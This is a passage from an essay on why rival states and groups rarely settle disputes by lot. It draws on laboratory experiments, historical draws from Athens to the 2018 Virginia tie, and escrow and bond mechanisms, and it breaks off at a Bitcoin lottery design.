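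| Recommendations | Points each if all obeyed | Obeyed "insist" | Obeyed "yield" | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 6.0 | 57% | 78% | 5.65 |
| Better than a coin | 6.3 | 74% | 73% | 5.44 |
| Worse than no advice | 4.8 | 48% | 63% | 5.18 |
| Not an equilibrium | 6.8 | 51% | 61% | 5.35 |

Without recommendations, players insisted 41 per cent of the time and earned 5.39 points, almost exactly as expected from uncoordinated play. The coin toss and the better-than-a-coin advice clearly changed what people did, while the other two kinds of recommendation had much less effect. Players were therefore probably not just trying to please the experimenters, since they would then have followed bad advice as readily as good. But the differences in earnings between the four kinds were small and not statistically significant.

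The coin toss is the most relevant to a settlement lottery. Losers yielded 78 per cent of the time, but winners insisted on their prize only 57 per cent of the time. The loser should still yield in this game, because yielding is the better choice as long as the winner is at least 40 per cent likely to insist. In the contest for the temple, that threshold is 62.5 per cent. If winners there insisted only as often as these students did, the loser could expect 26 from insisting and 22 from yielding, and would have no reason to follow the coin. Governments would probably insist more often, since insisting against a yielding opponent would get them 100 instead of 50, whereas it got a student 9 points instead of 7.

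Aldama, Draganoff and Pahwa (2025), in *An experiment in the role of identity in fostering coordination*, had 838 people play a single round online. Participants followed the recommendation about three-quarters of the time and were about 20 percentage points more willing to follow advice to yield than advice to insist. It made no difference whether their partner shared their taste in painters, which the experiment used to create a sense of shared group identity.

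Facing a computer that always followed the advice also made no substantial difference, which conflicts with what Cason and Sharma found. The instructions explained that following the advice paid if the other player did the same, and everyone had passed a quiz on the game, so doubt about the other player can't explain why some people disobeyed the advice when facing the computer. Some may have disliked being aggressive, even towards a machine. Others may not have thought very hard about a task that paid $2.29 on average.

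### Rival conventions

A coin toss is one of many possible conventions, and two sides that follow different ones can do worse than if they had none. Suppose A holds the temple and goes by possession, while B goes by the toss. Whenever B wins the toss, both insist and fight. Over many disputes, A would average 35 and B minus 15. *Coordination via correlation* makes the general point that an outside signal can improve on ordinary equilibria but also adds new ones, which makes it harder for players to settle on the same one. It is also always an equilibrium for both sides to ignore the signal, since neither gains by following a coin that the other ignores.

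Conventions based on history are especially open to dispute. One government may have held the temple first while the other held it longest or holds it now, and each will prefer the rule under which it wins. If the rule favors whoever arrives first, both may also spend heavily to get there first. A coin toss avoids both problems once the two sides have agreed to it.

### Seeming unwilling to yield

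The test of the coin assumed that neither side sees the other's choice before making its own. Suppose B loses the toss but moves soldiers into the temple before A's arrive, and makes it plain that they will stay. A must now either give up or start a fight worth minus 30, so it gives up even though it won the toss. A should yield even if it isn't certain that B will fight, as long as it thinks the probability is above 62.5 per cent.

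Leeson considers the same problem for the oracle, where one neighbour might be able to make his refusal known before the other responds. He argues that the second neighbour's faith in the oracle would make him hold out anyway, and that the first, knowing this, would back down. Two governments tossing a coin have no such faith to rely on. A government could try to build a reputation for always enforcing a toss it has won, but it might find a reputation for never yielding even more useful, and two governments that both had that reputation would fight.

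The result of a coin toss is even harder to uphold if the loser already holds the stake. A's soldiers can then refuse to give it up by staying where they are, and B has to start the fight to claim what it won. The coin is therefore most reliable when neither side holds the stake, or when both withdraw before the toss.

### Conventions that always favour the same side

Conventions that favour one side can arise without anyone proposing them. In *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, people played Hawk–Dove continuously for two minutes at a time. When everyone belonged to one group, play settled close to the uncoordinated equilibrium. When the experimenters split the same people into two groups and matched each person only with members of the other group, play moved towards an outcome in which one group insisted and the other yielded. In Duffy and Feltovich's rounds without recommendations,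 play also leaned towards one side in nine of 16 sessions, towards the players labelled "column" in six and those labelled "row" in three.

These outcomes are stable in the sense that a player who expects the other to insist does best to yield. But the side that always yields gets nothing, less than the 18.75 it could expect with no convention. Gintis gives the example of a town where north–south traffic always has right of way. This works on quiet days, but in heavy traffic the east–west drivers may never get across, so the town puts up signals that alternate the right of way. Drivers have good reason to stop at a red light because the crossing cars will keep going, but Gintis also assumes enough surveillance to remove any incentive to disobey.

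Rivals who meet repeatedly have no authority to direct them, as a town council directs traffic with signals, so the side that always yields may start refusing to yield to get better terms. Suppose a new stake of 100 comes up every round, A always wins under the existing convention, and B's discount factor is 0.9. If B expects A to agree eventually to a fair coin toss, B does better to fight for up to nine rounds, losing 30 in each, than to keep yielding. A would lose 30 instead of winning 100 in each of those rounds, so if it believes that B will keep fighting, it does better to offer the coin toss at the start.

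## Where people do settle disputes by lot

People have long drawn lots to decide who holds an office, who commands an army and who gets a captured ship. Few of these draws clearly replaced a fight, but they suggest what people will leave to chance and when the losers will accept the result. Philosophers have also asked when drawing lots is fair or sensible, which is a separate question from whether both sides would gain by it.

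### The case for drawing lots

In his essay *Fairness* (1990), the philosopher John Broome argues that being fair means meeting people's claims in proportion to their strength. Someone has a claim to a good if it is owed to that person in particular. If two people have equal claims to something only one can have, whoever goes without has an unmet claim. A lottery at least gives each an equal chance, which Broome regards as partly meeting both claims.

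Broome's best-known example is a mission so dangerous that whoever goes will probably die. One candidate has talents that make her more likely to succeed, but no more likely to survive. Her talents are a good reason to send her, but they don't weaken her claim to be spared, so sending her without a draw would still be unfair. Broome accepts that other considerations can outweigh this unfairness.

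In Broome's argument, the odds of a lottery depend on the strength of the rivals' claims. These odds can conflict with the ones rivals will accept instead of fighting, which depend on the strength of their armies. Suppose A and B have equal claims to a temple worth 100, A would win a fight 75 per cent of the time, and each side would suffer losses of 20 in a fight. Fighting is then worth 55 to A, while the fair coin toss that equal claims call for is worth 50, so A will refuse the toss.

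Peter Stone gives a different argument in *The Luck of the Draw* (2011). Nothing about the claimants affects the result of a draw, so a lottery keeps out bad reasons for choosing one of them, such as bribes, friendship or prejudice, along with good ones. Stone therefore thinks a lottery makes sense when the good reasons don't settle the matter and bad ones might influence the choice.

Jon Elster's *Solomonic Judgements* (1989) discusses choices that reasons can't settle, because the options are equally good, impossible to compare, or so close that finding the better one isn't worth the trouble. Elster applied the last of these to child custody. When both parents are fit to raise a child, a long court battle over which is slightly better can hurt the child more than a wrong choice would, and he considered tossing a coin as one alternative. A war over a temple also does a lot of damage, and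 winning it doesn't show who has the better claim.

### Offices and commands

Classical Athens chose most of its officials by lot, including the 500 members of the council that prepared the assembly's business. (Athenians elected their generals, presumably because they thought skill mattered more there.) Citizens put their names forward, and the winners served for a year. A man who lost had little reason to resist, because he could try again the next year, and little chance of succeeding if he did, because the city's courts backed the result.

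Stone's argument fits Greek practice well. Aristotle mentions in the *Politics* that the city of Heraea replaced elections with lots because voters kept choosing the men who had canvassed. In the fourth century BC, Athens also assigned jurors to courts by lot on the day of the trial, which left litigants very little time to bribe them.

Governments have also used lots to assign burdens. The American draft lottery of 1969 is a modern example, and the government could prosecute men who refused to serve.

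Rome's two consuls had reason to quarrel over provinces, because a province often came with the command of a war. The Senate chose the provinces, and the consuls drew lots for them unless they could agree on who took which. Each consul got a province, and the Senate's authority backed the result. Some draws were suspect. Cicero, consul in 63 BC, later hinted in a letter to Metellus Celer that he had helped to arrange the draw that gave Celer a province.

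The arrangement failed badly in 88 BC. The two consuls had agreed to abide by the lot, which gave Sulla the command against Mithridates, king of Pontus, in a war that promised plunder and fame. The other consul was Sulla's ally and doesn't seem to have objected. But Marius, an older general who had neither taken part in the draw nor agreed to abide by it, also wanted the command, and a tribune friendly to him got a law passed that transferred it to him. Sulla marched his army on Rome and took the command back.

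### A tied election in Virginia

Two candidates with the same number of votes have equal claims to a seat, and several American states break such ties by lot. Virginia did so in January 2018, with control of a legislative chamber at stake. Republican David Yancey seemed to have won the 94th District by ten votes until a recount put Democrat Shelly Simonds ahead by one. A three-judge court then accepted a disputed ballot as a vote for Yancey and declared a tie, according to MPR News' *Random drawing scheduled to break tie in disputed House race* (2017). The Associated Press (2017) reported that Democrats criticised the ruling and hinted at a legal challenge.

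Virginia officials broke a tie between Yancey and Simonds for a seat in the state House by drawing a name. They put each name in a film canister, stirred the canisters in a ceramic bowl and pulled out Yancey's, according to PBS's *Virginia officials to decide hotly contested House race by drawing a name* (2018). Courthouse News traced the method to a Virginia law of 1705. The draw gave Republicans a 51–49 majority, and Reuters noted that no earlier tie-break in the state had mattered so much to the House. If Simonds had won, the chamber would have split 50–50 and the parties would have had to share power.

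The draw was not quite final, because the loser could ask for another recount. Yancey had turned down a call to accept the result whatever it was, saying that he would not deny himself or his district "due process", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Republican wins drawing in Virginia to decide political majority of House*. The right to a recount was worth more to the Republicans, because the seat would stay empty while a recount was pending and they could use their majority of 50 to 49 to elect the speaker and fill the committees. They could probably have done this even if Yancey had lost the draw, as long as he asked for a recount in time. Simonds's party therefore had less than an even chance of sharing control, although she had an even chance of winning the seat in the draw.

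Simonds said after the draw that she might challenge it, but she conceded six days later. She had little to gain from a challenge. A recount wouldn't have stopped the Republicans from choosing a speaker, and another tie would have left Yancey the winner, according to CBN's *Dramatic Tie-Breaker Determines Balance of Power in VA House*. She also couldn't take the seat by force, and the next election was less than two years away. She ran against Yancey again in 2019 and won.

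### Drawing lots for the judge

People can also draw lots to choose who will decide a dispute. Britain and the United States agreed to do this in the 1794 *Treaty of Amity, Commerce and Navigation*, usually called the Jay Treaty, which set up three commissions to settle quarrels between them. One was to identify the "St. Croix" river that an earlier peace treaty had named as part of the border. Another was to value debts that Americans owed to British merchants from before the peace, and the third dealt mainly with American ships and cargoes that Britain had seized during its war with France.

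Each government named one commissioner for the river and two for each of the others. These commissioners had to agree on one more member. If they couldn't, each side would propose a name, and they would draw one of the two by lot in the presence of all the original members. The decisions were to be final.

The river commission didn't need to draw lots because its two original members agreed on Egbert Benson, an American, as the third. The British commissioner, Thomas Barclay, could have insisted on a draw, which would have given him an even chance of getting his own nominee. But Schwarzenberger (1978) notes in *Present-Day Relevance of the Jay Treaty Arbitrations* that Benson was Barclay's relation and had grown up in his family. Both governments accepted the commission's decision in 1798.

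The other two commissions did draw lots, and each country won once:

| | Debts to British merchants | Ships and cargoes |
|---|---|---|
| Where it met | Philadelphia | London |
| Fifth member drawn | John Guillemard, British | Colonel Trumbull, American |
| Side with three votes of five | Britain | United States |
| Who walked out | The Americans | The British, in reprisal |
| How it ended | Lump sum of $2,664,000 from the United States | Awards of $11,650,000 against Britain |

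The two sides disputed the power that a draw gave. On each commission, the two members in the minority denied that the majority could decide the extent of the commission's authority. Neither side seems to have complained that a draw was unfair.

The treaty also made it easy for the losers to stop a commission's work by staying away, because a commission could act only if at least one member named by each government was present. The American members in Philadelphia did this, and their government neither sent them back nor replaced them. Britain considered this a breach of the treaty and withdrew its own members from the London commission.

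British ministers had accepted the draw they lost much more readily. When the British commissioners in London questioned the commission's authority, the Lord Chancellor called their doubt absurd, and the foreign secretary told them to decide every question according to their consciences. Schwarzenberger remarks drily that their consciences then "operated wonderfully".

The two governments ended the deadlock by negotiation in 1802. The United States paid the lump sum for the debts, and the London commission resumed work after a break of two and a half years and finished in 1804. Having two commissions probably helped, because Americans were owed money through the London one, which Britain had suspended, and this gave their government a reason to settle the debts. The lot had given Britain three of the five votes, but that majority was worth less than it might seem, because the merchants had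 claimed about $25 million, much more than the lump sum, although many of their claims may have been inflated.

At the convention that drafted the United States constitution in 1787, James Wilson similarly proposed that a small group of legislators, drawn by lot, should choose the president. Cole (2016), in *An element of chance*, says the proposal came amid increasingly difficult disputes over almost every aspect of the election. The convention didn't adopt it.

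### Warships and a carriage

The U.S. State Department's *Report by the Technical Subcommittee on Disposition of the German Navy* (1945) records a plan to divide what was left of the German surface fleet equally among the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. A joint commission would recommend which ships went to whom, and each country could inspect them first, but the plan doesn't mention drawing lots.

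Equal shares were hard to make because only one large ship was much of a prize. According to the Naval Historical Review (2001), the only heavy ships still afloat were the heavy cruiser Prinz Eugen and the light cruisers Nürnberg and Leipzig, and the Leipzig was a virtual wreck. GreGen (2019) writes in *Navy's Most Unwanted Ship* that the Soviet Union badly wanted the Prinz Eugen and the Americans were determined to prevent that. In this account, the Allies made three lists of ships, put them in a hat and let the Soviets draw first. The Soviets drew the list with the Nürnberg, and the Americans got the Prinz Eugen.

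GreGen is a blogger, and the hat may be an embellishment, but the result matches a January 1946 newspaper report, *Germ Fleet Remnants*, in which each country gets one cruiser. Drawing three lists from a hat would have suited the Americans quite well if they mainly wanted to keep the Prinz Eugen out of Soviet hands, since there was a two-in-three chance that she would go to them or to Britain. That would fit with their using her as a target in the atomic bomb tests at Bikini Atoll in 1946. She capsized that December.

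The Soviet Union took the Nürnberg and put her into service as the Admiral Makarov. No court could have made it accept the smaller ship, but it had little reason to refuse. It had received a third of the fleet and still needed its allies' cooperation on much larger questions, including how to run occupied Germany.

The same three powers also planned to draw lots for Italian warships, according to a report of August 1946, *Disposal of Italian Fleet*. They had first agreed which vessels would go to Greece, France and Albania. The Soviet Union was still holding warships that Britain and the United States had lent it during the war, and it was reluctant to return them until it knew exactly which Italian ships it would get.

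India and Pakistan are said to have tossed a coin in 1947 for the viceroy's gilded state carriage. Officials were dividing the property of British India between the two new countries, down to office furniture, but the carriage couldn't be usefully split. In the usual version, an officer from each side called the toss and India won, though some accounts have them tossing for a whole set of carriages. Pakistan let India keep the carriage, and Indian presidents later rode in it on state occasions. The two countries did not settle Kashmir by lot, and they were fighting over it by the end of October.

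### Mafia bosses and Norse kings

Of the cases in this section, Fearon's example of Mafia bosses drawing lots for building contracts comes closest to a lottery between armed groups. The evidence is thin, because the example rests on a single page of Diego Gambetta's *The Sicilian Mafia* (1993).

Drawing lots would make sense for them, though. No court will enforce an agreement to share out rigged contracts, but new contracts keep coming up, and a family that seizes one it lost can expect trouble over the next. Suppose a contract comes up every three months, with the same stake and costs as in the earlier example of repeated draws. A losing family should then accept the result if it gives the next round at least 0.6 of the weight it gives this one. A boss who discounts the future by 20 per cent a year gives the next contract a weight of about 0.95. A three-in-ten chance of death or prison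 before then would reduce that to 0.66, which is still high enough for him to accept the result.

In a saga written in about 1230, the Icelandic historian Snorri Sturluson tells how Olaf of Norway and Olaf of Sweden agreed in about 1020 to throw two dice for Hising, with the higher throw winning. Hising, now an island within the city of Gothenburg, had belonged sometimes to Norway and sometimes to the Swedish side. In Snorri's account, the Swedish king threw two sixes and told his rival there was no need to bother. The Norwegian king also threw two sixes, and the Swede then threw two more. On the Norwegian's last throw, one die showed a six and the other split in half, showing a six and a one, so he won with thirteen and the kings parted as friends.

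The story is best read as a legend about divine favour. Three double sixes in a row have a 1 in 46,656 chance, and the die then breaks as well. The Norwegian king was a saint by Snorri's time, and in the story he remarks that God could easily give him the throw he needs. The story still suggests that Snorri's readers could imagine kings settling a border this way, although they may have found it easier to accept because God chose the winner.

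### Which disputes people leave to a draw

In most of these cases, the claimants had accepted before the draw that their claims were equal. The votes were tied, the consuls held the same rank, and the Allies had agreed to take a third each. Reaching that agreement is often the hardest part of a dispute, and afterward they needed the draw only to decide who got what. Thailand and Cambodia have not agreed that their claims to the temple are equal.

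The losers also usually had something left to protect. An Athenian who lost the draw could put his name forward again, a consul still had a province, and the Soviet Union had its third of the fleet. When the stake was small, as with the carriage, the embarrassment of refusing the result would have outweighed the value of the thing itself.

Virginia shows that a draw can settle something much bigger when a strong legal system backs it. If Gambetta's account is right, the Mafia's draws show that people can settle disputes by lot without a court when the stakes come up often enough. The Jay Treaty is harder to classify. Choosing a judge by lot should be easier to accept than drawing for the stake itself, because the loser of the draw may still win the case. But once the fifth member, chosen by lot, began voting with his own country, the Americans could see that they would lose the debt cases,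 and they left.

Hising does not fit the pattern at all. In that story, two kings settle a land dispute with a single game, and nobody is there to enforce the result, but it is also the story in which a die splits. No armed ruler in the better-documented cases gives up territory he already holds because he lost a draw.

A handful of famous cases can't show how often drawing lots works. Chroniclers are more likely to record a coin toss that settled a dispute than one the loser later ignored, and if a war followed, they would probably write about the war instead of the toss. Governments that settled a serious dispute by lot would also have good reason to keep quiet about it and call the result a compromise.

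## Why states and political groups almost never settle disputes by lot

There seems to be no count of how often rival states or armed groups have settled a dispute by lot. One would be hard to make, because wars and arbitrations leave records, but a draw that an adviser considered and dropped leaves none. Still, a draw that moved a border between two armed states would have been unusual enough for someone to record, and the only well-known example is in the saga of the two Olafs.

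Most leaders have probably never considered drawing lots. If they liked the idea and only feared that the loser would cheat, we would expect diplomats to have proposed it and rejected it for that reason, as they have with many disarmament plans. Failed proposals of this kind are at least very hard to find.

Most disputes between states end without a war. So we need to explain both why some end in a fight and why the others end in a treaty, a payment or a court ruling but hardly ever in a lottery.

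### Payments, confidence and leaders' costs

States and political groups rarely settle disputes by lot, probably mostly because they can usually trade, divide the stakes or pay each other instead, and a cautious government will prefer that to a gamble. This doesn't fully explain the rarity, because rivals also fail to use lots when those alternatives are unavailable. Thailand and Cambodia, for example, fought over the temple at Ta Krabey, which neither side would divide or sell.

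Confidence in victory explains some wars, since no lottery odds can satisfy two rivals who are both sure enough of winning. But this confidence should fade as a war goes on and each side learns what the other can do. Powell cites later work by Fearon, who found that after a few years of an insurgency both sides usually understand each other's capabilities, tactics and resolve quite well. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. If overconfidence were the main obstacle, some of these long wars should have ended in a lottery, with odds based on what both sides had learned from the fighting, but no well-known one did.

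Leaders who don't suffer in a war themselves have less reason to avoid one. Fearon left such leaders out of his theory but thought they mattered a lot in practice. If they are the reason lots are rarely used, drawing lots should be more common among leaders who could be hurt or killed in a fight themselves. The Mafia bosses who reportedly drew lots for building contracts fit this prediction, but they also had future contracts to protect, so we can't tell whether those or the personal danger mattered more.

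Overconfidence makes rivals less willing to accept any peaceful settlement, and so does having leaders who are sheltered from the harm of war. But governments regularly agree to divide what is in dispute or to settle it with payments, so neither factor can explain why drawing lots is so much rarer than other peaceful settlements.

### Why states obey tribunals

Powell's explanation, that nobody can make the loser of a lottery accept the result, works better here because a split leaves both sides with something to lose. But if enforcement were the only obstacle, we would expect people under a working legal system to be happy to draw lots. We would also expect states to ignore tribunals as readily as coin tosses, because no police enforce either result.

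*Decisions by coin toss* (Keren and Teigen, 2010) describes a survey in which Oberholzer-Gee, Bohnet and Frey asked a large representative sample how Switzerland should choose a site for nuclear waste. Only 26 per cent found a lottery acceptable, although the Swiss state could have enforced the result. Respondents preferred negotiations, a decision by foreign experts, or the existing procedure, which required parliament's approval. Leaving the decision to foreign experts also means giving up control, so loss of control can't be the whole objection to a lottery.

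States also obey tribunals more often than they would if compliance depended only on enforcement. After the International Court of Justice's 1962 ruling on Preah Vihear, Thailand protested but withdrew its guards. Israel handed the beach resort of Taba to Egypt in 1989 after losing an arbitration. In 1994 the court awarded Chad the Aouzou Strip, over which Chad and Libya had fought in the 1980s, and Libyan troops left within four months. But losers sometimes refuse to comply. Argentina rejected a 1977 award that gave Chile three islands near the Beagle Channel, and the two countries came close to war the next year. Ethiopia held the town of Badme for many years after a boundary commission placed it in Eritrea in 2002.

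Governments mostly send tribunals disputes they are willing to risk losing, so a list like this makes tribunals look stronger than they are. But governments could settle those same disputes by coin toss and don't, so some other difference between a ruling and a coin toss must explain their choice.

Two overconfident governments can both expect to win in court or in a small-scale contest, but not in a lottery. A tribunal can also give each side part of what it asked for.

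Courts also give reasons for their rulings, which may partly make up for the lack of police to enforce them. A loser who fights on after a fair toss breaks a promise, but the toss hasn't weakened its claim. Fighting on after a court ruling breaks the same promise, and other governments have more reason to side against the loser because judges have publicly said that the land belongs to its rival.

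Suppose, as before, that fighting over the stake of 100 is worth 30 to the loser. It would accept a tribunal's ruling if it stood to lose 40 in trade, aid and support by defying it, but would fight after a coin toss if defying the result meant losing only 20. Powell would then be right that commitment is the obstacle, but states would be unable to commit to a toss partly because it gives nobody a reason to take the winner's side.

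### The demand for reasons

Leaders also have to justify a defeat at home. A leader who loses a battle can say that the army fought bravely against a stronger enemy, but one who loses a toss has to explain why he agreed to it and can blame only luck for the result. This difference is easy to exaggerate, because leaders who lose wars often lose office too, and hardly any leaders have lost a toss, so there is little to compare.

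Football had a similar problem when a coin toss decided the 1968 European Championship semi-final between Italy and the Soviet Union. People disliked the toss so much that penalty kicks later replaced it. Keren and Teigen think that penalties are also largely a matter of luck, but that the show of skill hides this.

If people want reasons for their own sake, they should dislike coin tosses even when nobody can defy the result and they admit that the arguments are evenly balanced. Keren and Teigen tested this in ten experiments, mostly with Dutch students. In the basic story, a woman of 69 and a man of 32 arrive at a hospital after a car crash, and only one intensive care place is free. The crash was the man's fault, but he has longer to live. Some students judged whether the case for saving one patient was stronger or the two cases were equal. Others chose between saving her, saving him and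 tossing a coin. Several experiments repeated this comparison with other decisions.

| Decision | Judged the arguments equal | Chose the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the intensive care place | 59% | 17% |
| The same, when asked what is fairest | 76% | 36% |
| Who gets a kidney | 53% | 26% |
| Whose name goes first on an article | 42% | 30% |
| Whether to go to a play or a concert | 42% | 52% |

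In the medical cases, far more students called the arguments equal than would toss a coin. The differences weren't statistically significant in the cases about authorship and an evening out, so people seem to object to tossing a coin mainly when a lot is at stake.

This dislike persisted even when both patients were middle-aged women and there was no obvious reason to prefer either. Students who hadn't seen another version still rated the coin's acceptability at about 3 out of 10. Stressing that the two doctors were set in their opposing views raised the share choosing the coin from 23 to 48 per cent. In the kidney case, the coin's rating rose from 3.7 to 5.5 when the doctor was distantly related to one of the patients. People may therefore accept a coin more readily as protection against a biased judge than as a substitute for a fair one.

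When the students compared four random methods, they ranked a coin toss the fairest more often than any other. But fewer of them supported a random choice when it was described more concretely. For the intensive care place, 78 per cent would give the two patients an equal chance and 67 per cent would "use a random device", but only 30 per cent would toss a coin.

These students were asked about a coin that would replace a doctor's judgement, and people might like a coin better when the alternative is a war between armed rivals. The case of the deadlocked doctors comes closest to that situation, and even there about half the students refused the coin.

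Who tosses the coin may also matter. Keren and Teigen describe an experiment by Beattie and colleagues in which people imagined being a trustee who had to settle which of two daughters would get an estate's one valuable piano. Of these people, 63 per cent preferred to have someone else toss a coin for it, and 29 per cent preferred to decide themselves. *Toss and Turn or Toss and Stop?* notes that people are more willing to hand over a decision when they want to avoid blame. A leader might welcome a draw for the same reason, but only if the public would not blame the leader for agreeing to it.

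### Judges who tossed coins

American courts have punished judges for deciding by coin toss. In Virginia, Judge James Shull twice tossed a coin in the courtroom when two parents couldn't agree on who would get the preferred part of a holiday visit. He said that neither parent had objected, and that he had wanted to push them to settle it themselves by showing that his own decision would be as random as a coin toss. He later conceded that tossing a coin was wrong. Writing for the state Supreme Court in *Judicial Inquiry and Review Commission of Virginia v. James Michael Shull*, Justice Keenan (2007) said that a toss suggests courts don't decide cases on their merits, and that it can make it harder for the parties to accept the result and for the public to respect judges.

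The court removed Shull from office partly for the coin toss and partly for his conduct in another case, which it considered even worse. In that case he had telephoned a hospital about a disputed fact without the parties taking part, and had twice made a woman lower her trousers in court so that he could inspect a wound. Keren and Teigen mention a Michigan judge who was publicly reprimanded for tossing a coin to decide where two girls would spend Christmas. That reprimand is probably a better guide to how seriously courts take a coin toss by itself.

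Virginia also breaks tied elections by lot, and nobody disciplined the officials who drew David Yancey's name in 2018. The law provided for the draw, and the votes gave them no reason to prefer either candidate. A judge, by contrast, is supposed to find a reason to prefer one side. After a shipwreck in 1841, crew members threw passengers out of an overcrowded lifeboat, and an American judge faulted them for not drawing lots, holding that people with equal rights should have had an equal chance.

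Two governments that claim the same temple are more like the parents in Shull's court than the candidates in Virginia. Each says history and law support its claim, and to agree to a coin toss, it would have to set those arguments aside.

### Claims that people won't put to chance

Even good odds may insult some claimants if they hold the disputed thing as a sacred value, which means they refuse to trade it for any material benefit. Someone who believes that God gave a hill to their people may see accepting a 60 per cent chance of keeping it as gambling with something that isn't theirs to stake. They would then see the chance of getting a holy place as indivisible, just as Hassner says people see the place itself.

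If so, improving an offer could make people angrier, which the arithmetic of bargaining doesn't predict. In earlier laboratory studies, proposals to sell something sacred outraged people, though they may accept trading one sacred value for another. This kind of research, including that of Tetlock and colleagues, has often relied on American college students, as *Reframing Sacred Values* points out. For *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007), Ginges, Atran and colleagues instead questioned people with a direct stake in a real conflict: 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza.

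Each person responded to one of three kinds of hypothetical peace deal. One version for settlers went like this:

- In the basic deal, Israel would give up 99 per cent of the West Bank and there would be two states.
- In the deal with a material benefit, the United States would also pay Israel a billion dollars a year for 100 years.
- In the deal with a symbolic concession, the Palestinians would also give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them.

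Among the settlers, 46 per cent ruled out giving up land whatever the benefit. Just over half the students and roughly 80 per cent of the refugees took a similar position on their own central claims. Adding a material benefit increased anger and support for violence among these people, but reduced both among those who disliked the deals without ruling out compromise. A symbolic concession made those who had ruled out compromise less hostile. A settler's odds of strongly supporting a violent response fell by three-quarters, and a student's odds of feeling intense anger fell by about half. People didn't seem to think the concession made the deals more likely to work. According to a 2018 newsletter from the Library of Social Science, material incentives can also backfire among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians.

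No deal in these experiments included a draw, so we can only guess how people would have reacted to one. Better odds might have offended them just as money did. But a draw puts both sides' claims at risk, which is a little like the mutual sacrifice that made people less hostile. Some believers might prefer a draw if they think God decides how the dice fall, as in the story of Hising. Sacred values can't explain why states don't draw lots for fishing grounds or oil fields.

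### The Spanish throne

In Fearon's example of the Spanish throne in 1870, domestic politics ruled out letting the rival candidates take turns, even with three years for one and one year for the other. A draw would have been less odd, since Spain would have had only one king, but Spaniards would have had to live under a king chosen by lot to suit foreign governments. Even Amadeo, the Italian prince their parliament elected later that year, gave up the throne in 1873 for lack of support.

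The Franco-Prussian War is a poor test of whether a lottery for the Spanish throne could have prevented a war. Leopold of Hohenzollern, the candidate France objected to, withdrew a week before France declared war on Prussia. After he withdrew, the French government demanded that Prussia promise never to support his candidacy again. The Prussian king refused, and Bismarck published an edited account that made the refusal sound insulting. By then the quarrel was largely about prestige, which a draw for the throne wouldn't have settled.

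Domestic opinion may not fully explain why states avoid lots. If it did, rulers who answered to few people should have used them more than modern governments do, but the rulers at the Congress of Vienna in 1814–15 aren't known for drawing lots for land. Fearon thought they could still trade land fairly easily, and because they could buy it, swap it or marry into it, they had less need of a draw. But they also went to great trouble to justify their claims by descent or treaty, which suggests that the demand for reasons is older than nationalism.

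### If AI agents did the bargaining

Several of these obstacles would remain if AI agents negotiated in place of governments or companies. The loser of a draw could still gain by fighting, and two agents could both be too confident of winning. An agent acting for a company will also be too willing to fight if its goal leaves out some of the company's losses from a dispute, like a leader who escapes the losses of war. Payments might replace draws even more often than they do now, because software can trade small sums quickly.

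An agent may not dislike coin tosses or treat any land as sacred, and it has no voters, but the people it acts for may have all these reasons to reject what it agrees to. Keren and Teigen's results suggest that they would object mainly when the stakes are high. They might let two agents toss a coin for a delivery slot as readily as students would for a play or a concert, but not for a kidney or a province. They might also approve the rules in advance, since "an equal chance" sounds better than a coin toss, and then reject the rules after losing.

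An agent could explain that it agreed to the draw because a fight was worth 30 on average and the draw was worth 50. This is a good reason for holding the draw, but the losing side's soldiers and voters would ask why the other side should have the temple, which this reason doesn't explain.

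## Escrow, bonds and automated enforcement

If A and B don't trust each other to accept losing the draw, they can give the power to enforce the result to an outsider such as a bank, a neutral government or a computer program. The outsider can hold the stake in escrow, out of both sides' control, and hand it to the winner. Or it can hold a bond, a deposit that a side forfeits if it contests the result.

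### Putting the stake in escrow

Escrow helps most when one side already holds the stake and could refuse to leave after losing. If A's soldiers occupy the temple, neutral guards replace them before the draw and admit the winner afterward.

But once the guards go home, the loser can attack the winner, and a fight is still worth 30 to the loser. Escrow is therefore enough only if the winner can keep the stake safe afterwards, as with money in a bank account. If the guards stay, they protect the temple as the winner's fortifications did in the earlier example, where cutting the loser's chance of winning a fight to 20 per cent was enough to remove any gain from attacking. If fighting cost the loser only 5 instead of 20, the guards would have to cut that chance to 5 per cent.

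Hostile governments have used escrow for money. In January 1981, to end the crisis over 52 American hostages in Iran, the United States moved nearly 8 billion dollars of frozen Iranian assets into an account that Algeria's central bank held in London. Iran got its share once Algeria certified that the hostages had left Iran. Iran also left a billion dollars in another account to pay Americans who won claims against it, and had to refill that account whenever the balance fell below 500 million dollars.

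### How large a bond must be

Suppose A and B each deposit a bond before the draw, and B loses the draw. If B accepts the result, it keeps its bond. If it fights, it forfeits the bond and gets the 30 that fighting is worth to it. So the bond must be at least 30 to leave B no reason to fight.

In general, the bond must be worth at least as much as the loser expects to get from fighting. A side with a 70 per cent chance of winning needs a bond of 50. The required amount depends on the side's own estimate of its chance, so a loser that wrongly puts it at 80 per cent needs a bond of 60.

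The bonds also have to be held where the winner of a fight can't reach them. If the winner could seize both deposits, B would have an even chance of losing its own or gaining the other side's. These would cancel out on average, so B would still gain 30 by fighting, however large the bonds were. If B had a 70 per cent chance of winning, larger bonds would make fighting more attractive, because they would add to the prize. If the winner could recover only its own deposit, each bond would have to be 60 to offset B's gain from fighting at even odds.

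If the outsider returns the bond after five years, B can collect it and then attack. But if B can never get the bond back or earn anything from it, B loses nothing more by attacking. The outsider should therefore invest the bond and pay B the income for as long as B leaves the temple alone.

Each side could deposit 15 instead of raising the whole 30 itself. The loser of the draw would receive the income from both deposits for as long as it kept the peace, so it would have 30 to lose by fighting. The winner would end up with 85 and the loser with 15, so the draw would still be worth 50 to each side beforehand. This would work for the rivals in the earlier example who could each raise only 20.

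Forfeited money shouldn't go to the other side. If A received B's bond after an attack by B, A would have a reason to provoke or fake one.

### A lottery that pays out by itself

When the stake is money, the parties can link the payment to the draw so that the loser never has to hand anything over. Andrychowicz, Dziembowski and colleagues (2013), in *Secure Multiparty Computations on Bitcoin*, designed a lottery of this kind and ran its transactions on the real Bitcoin network. It relies on conditions that a Bitcoin payment can carry, such as a secret that the recipient must publish or a date before which nobody can collect.

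With two players who each bet 1 bitcoin, the lottery works like this:

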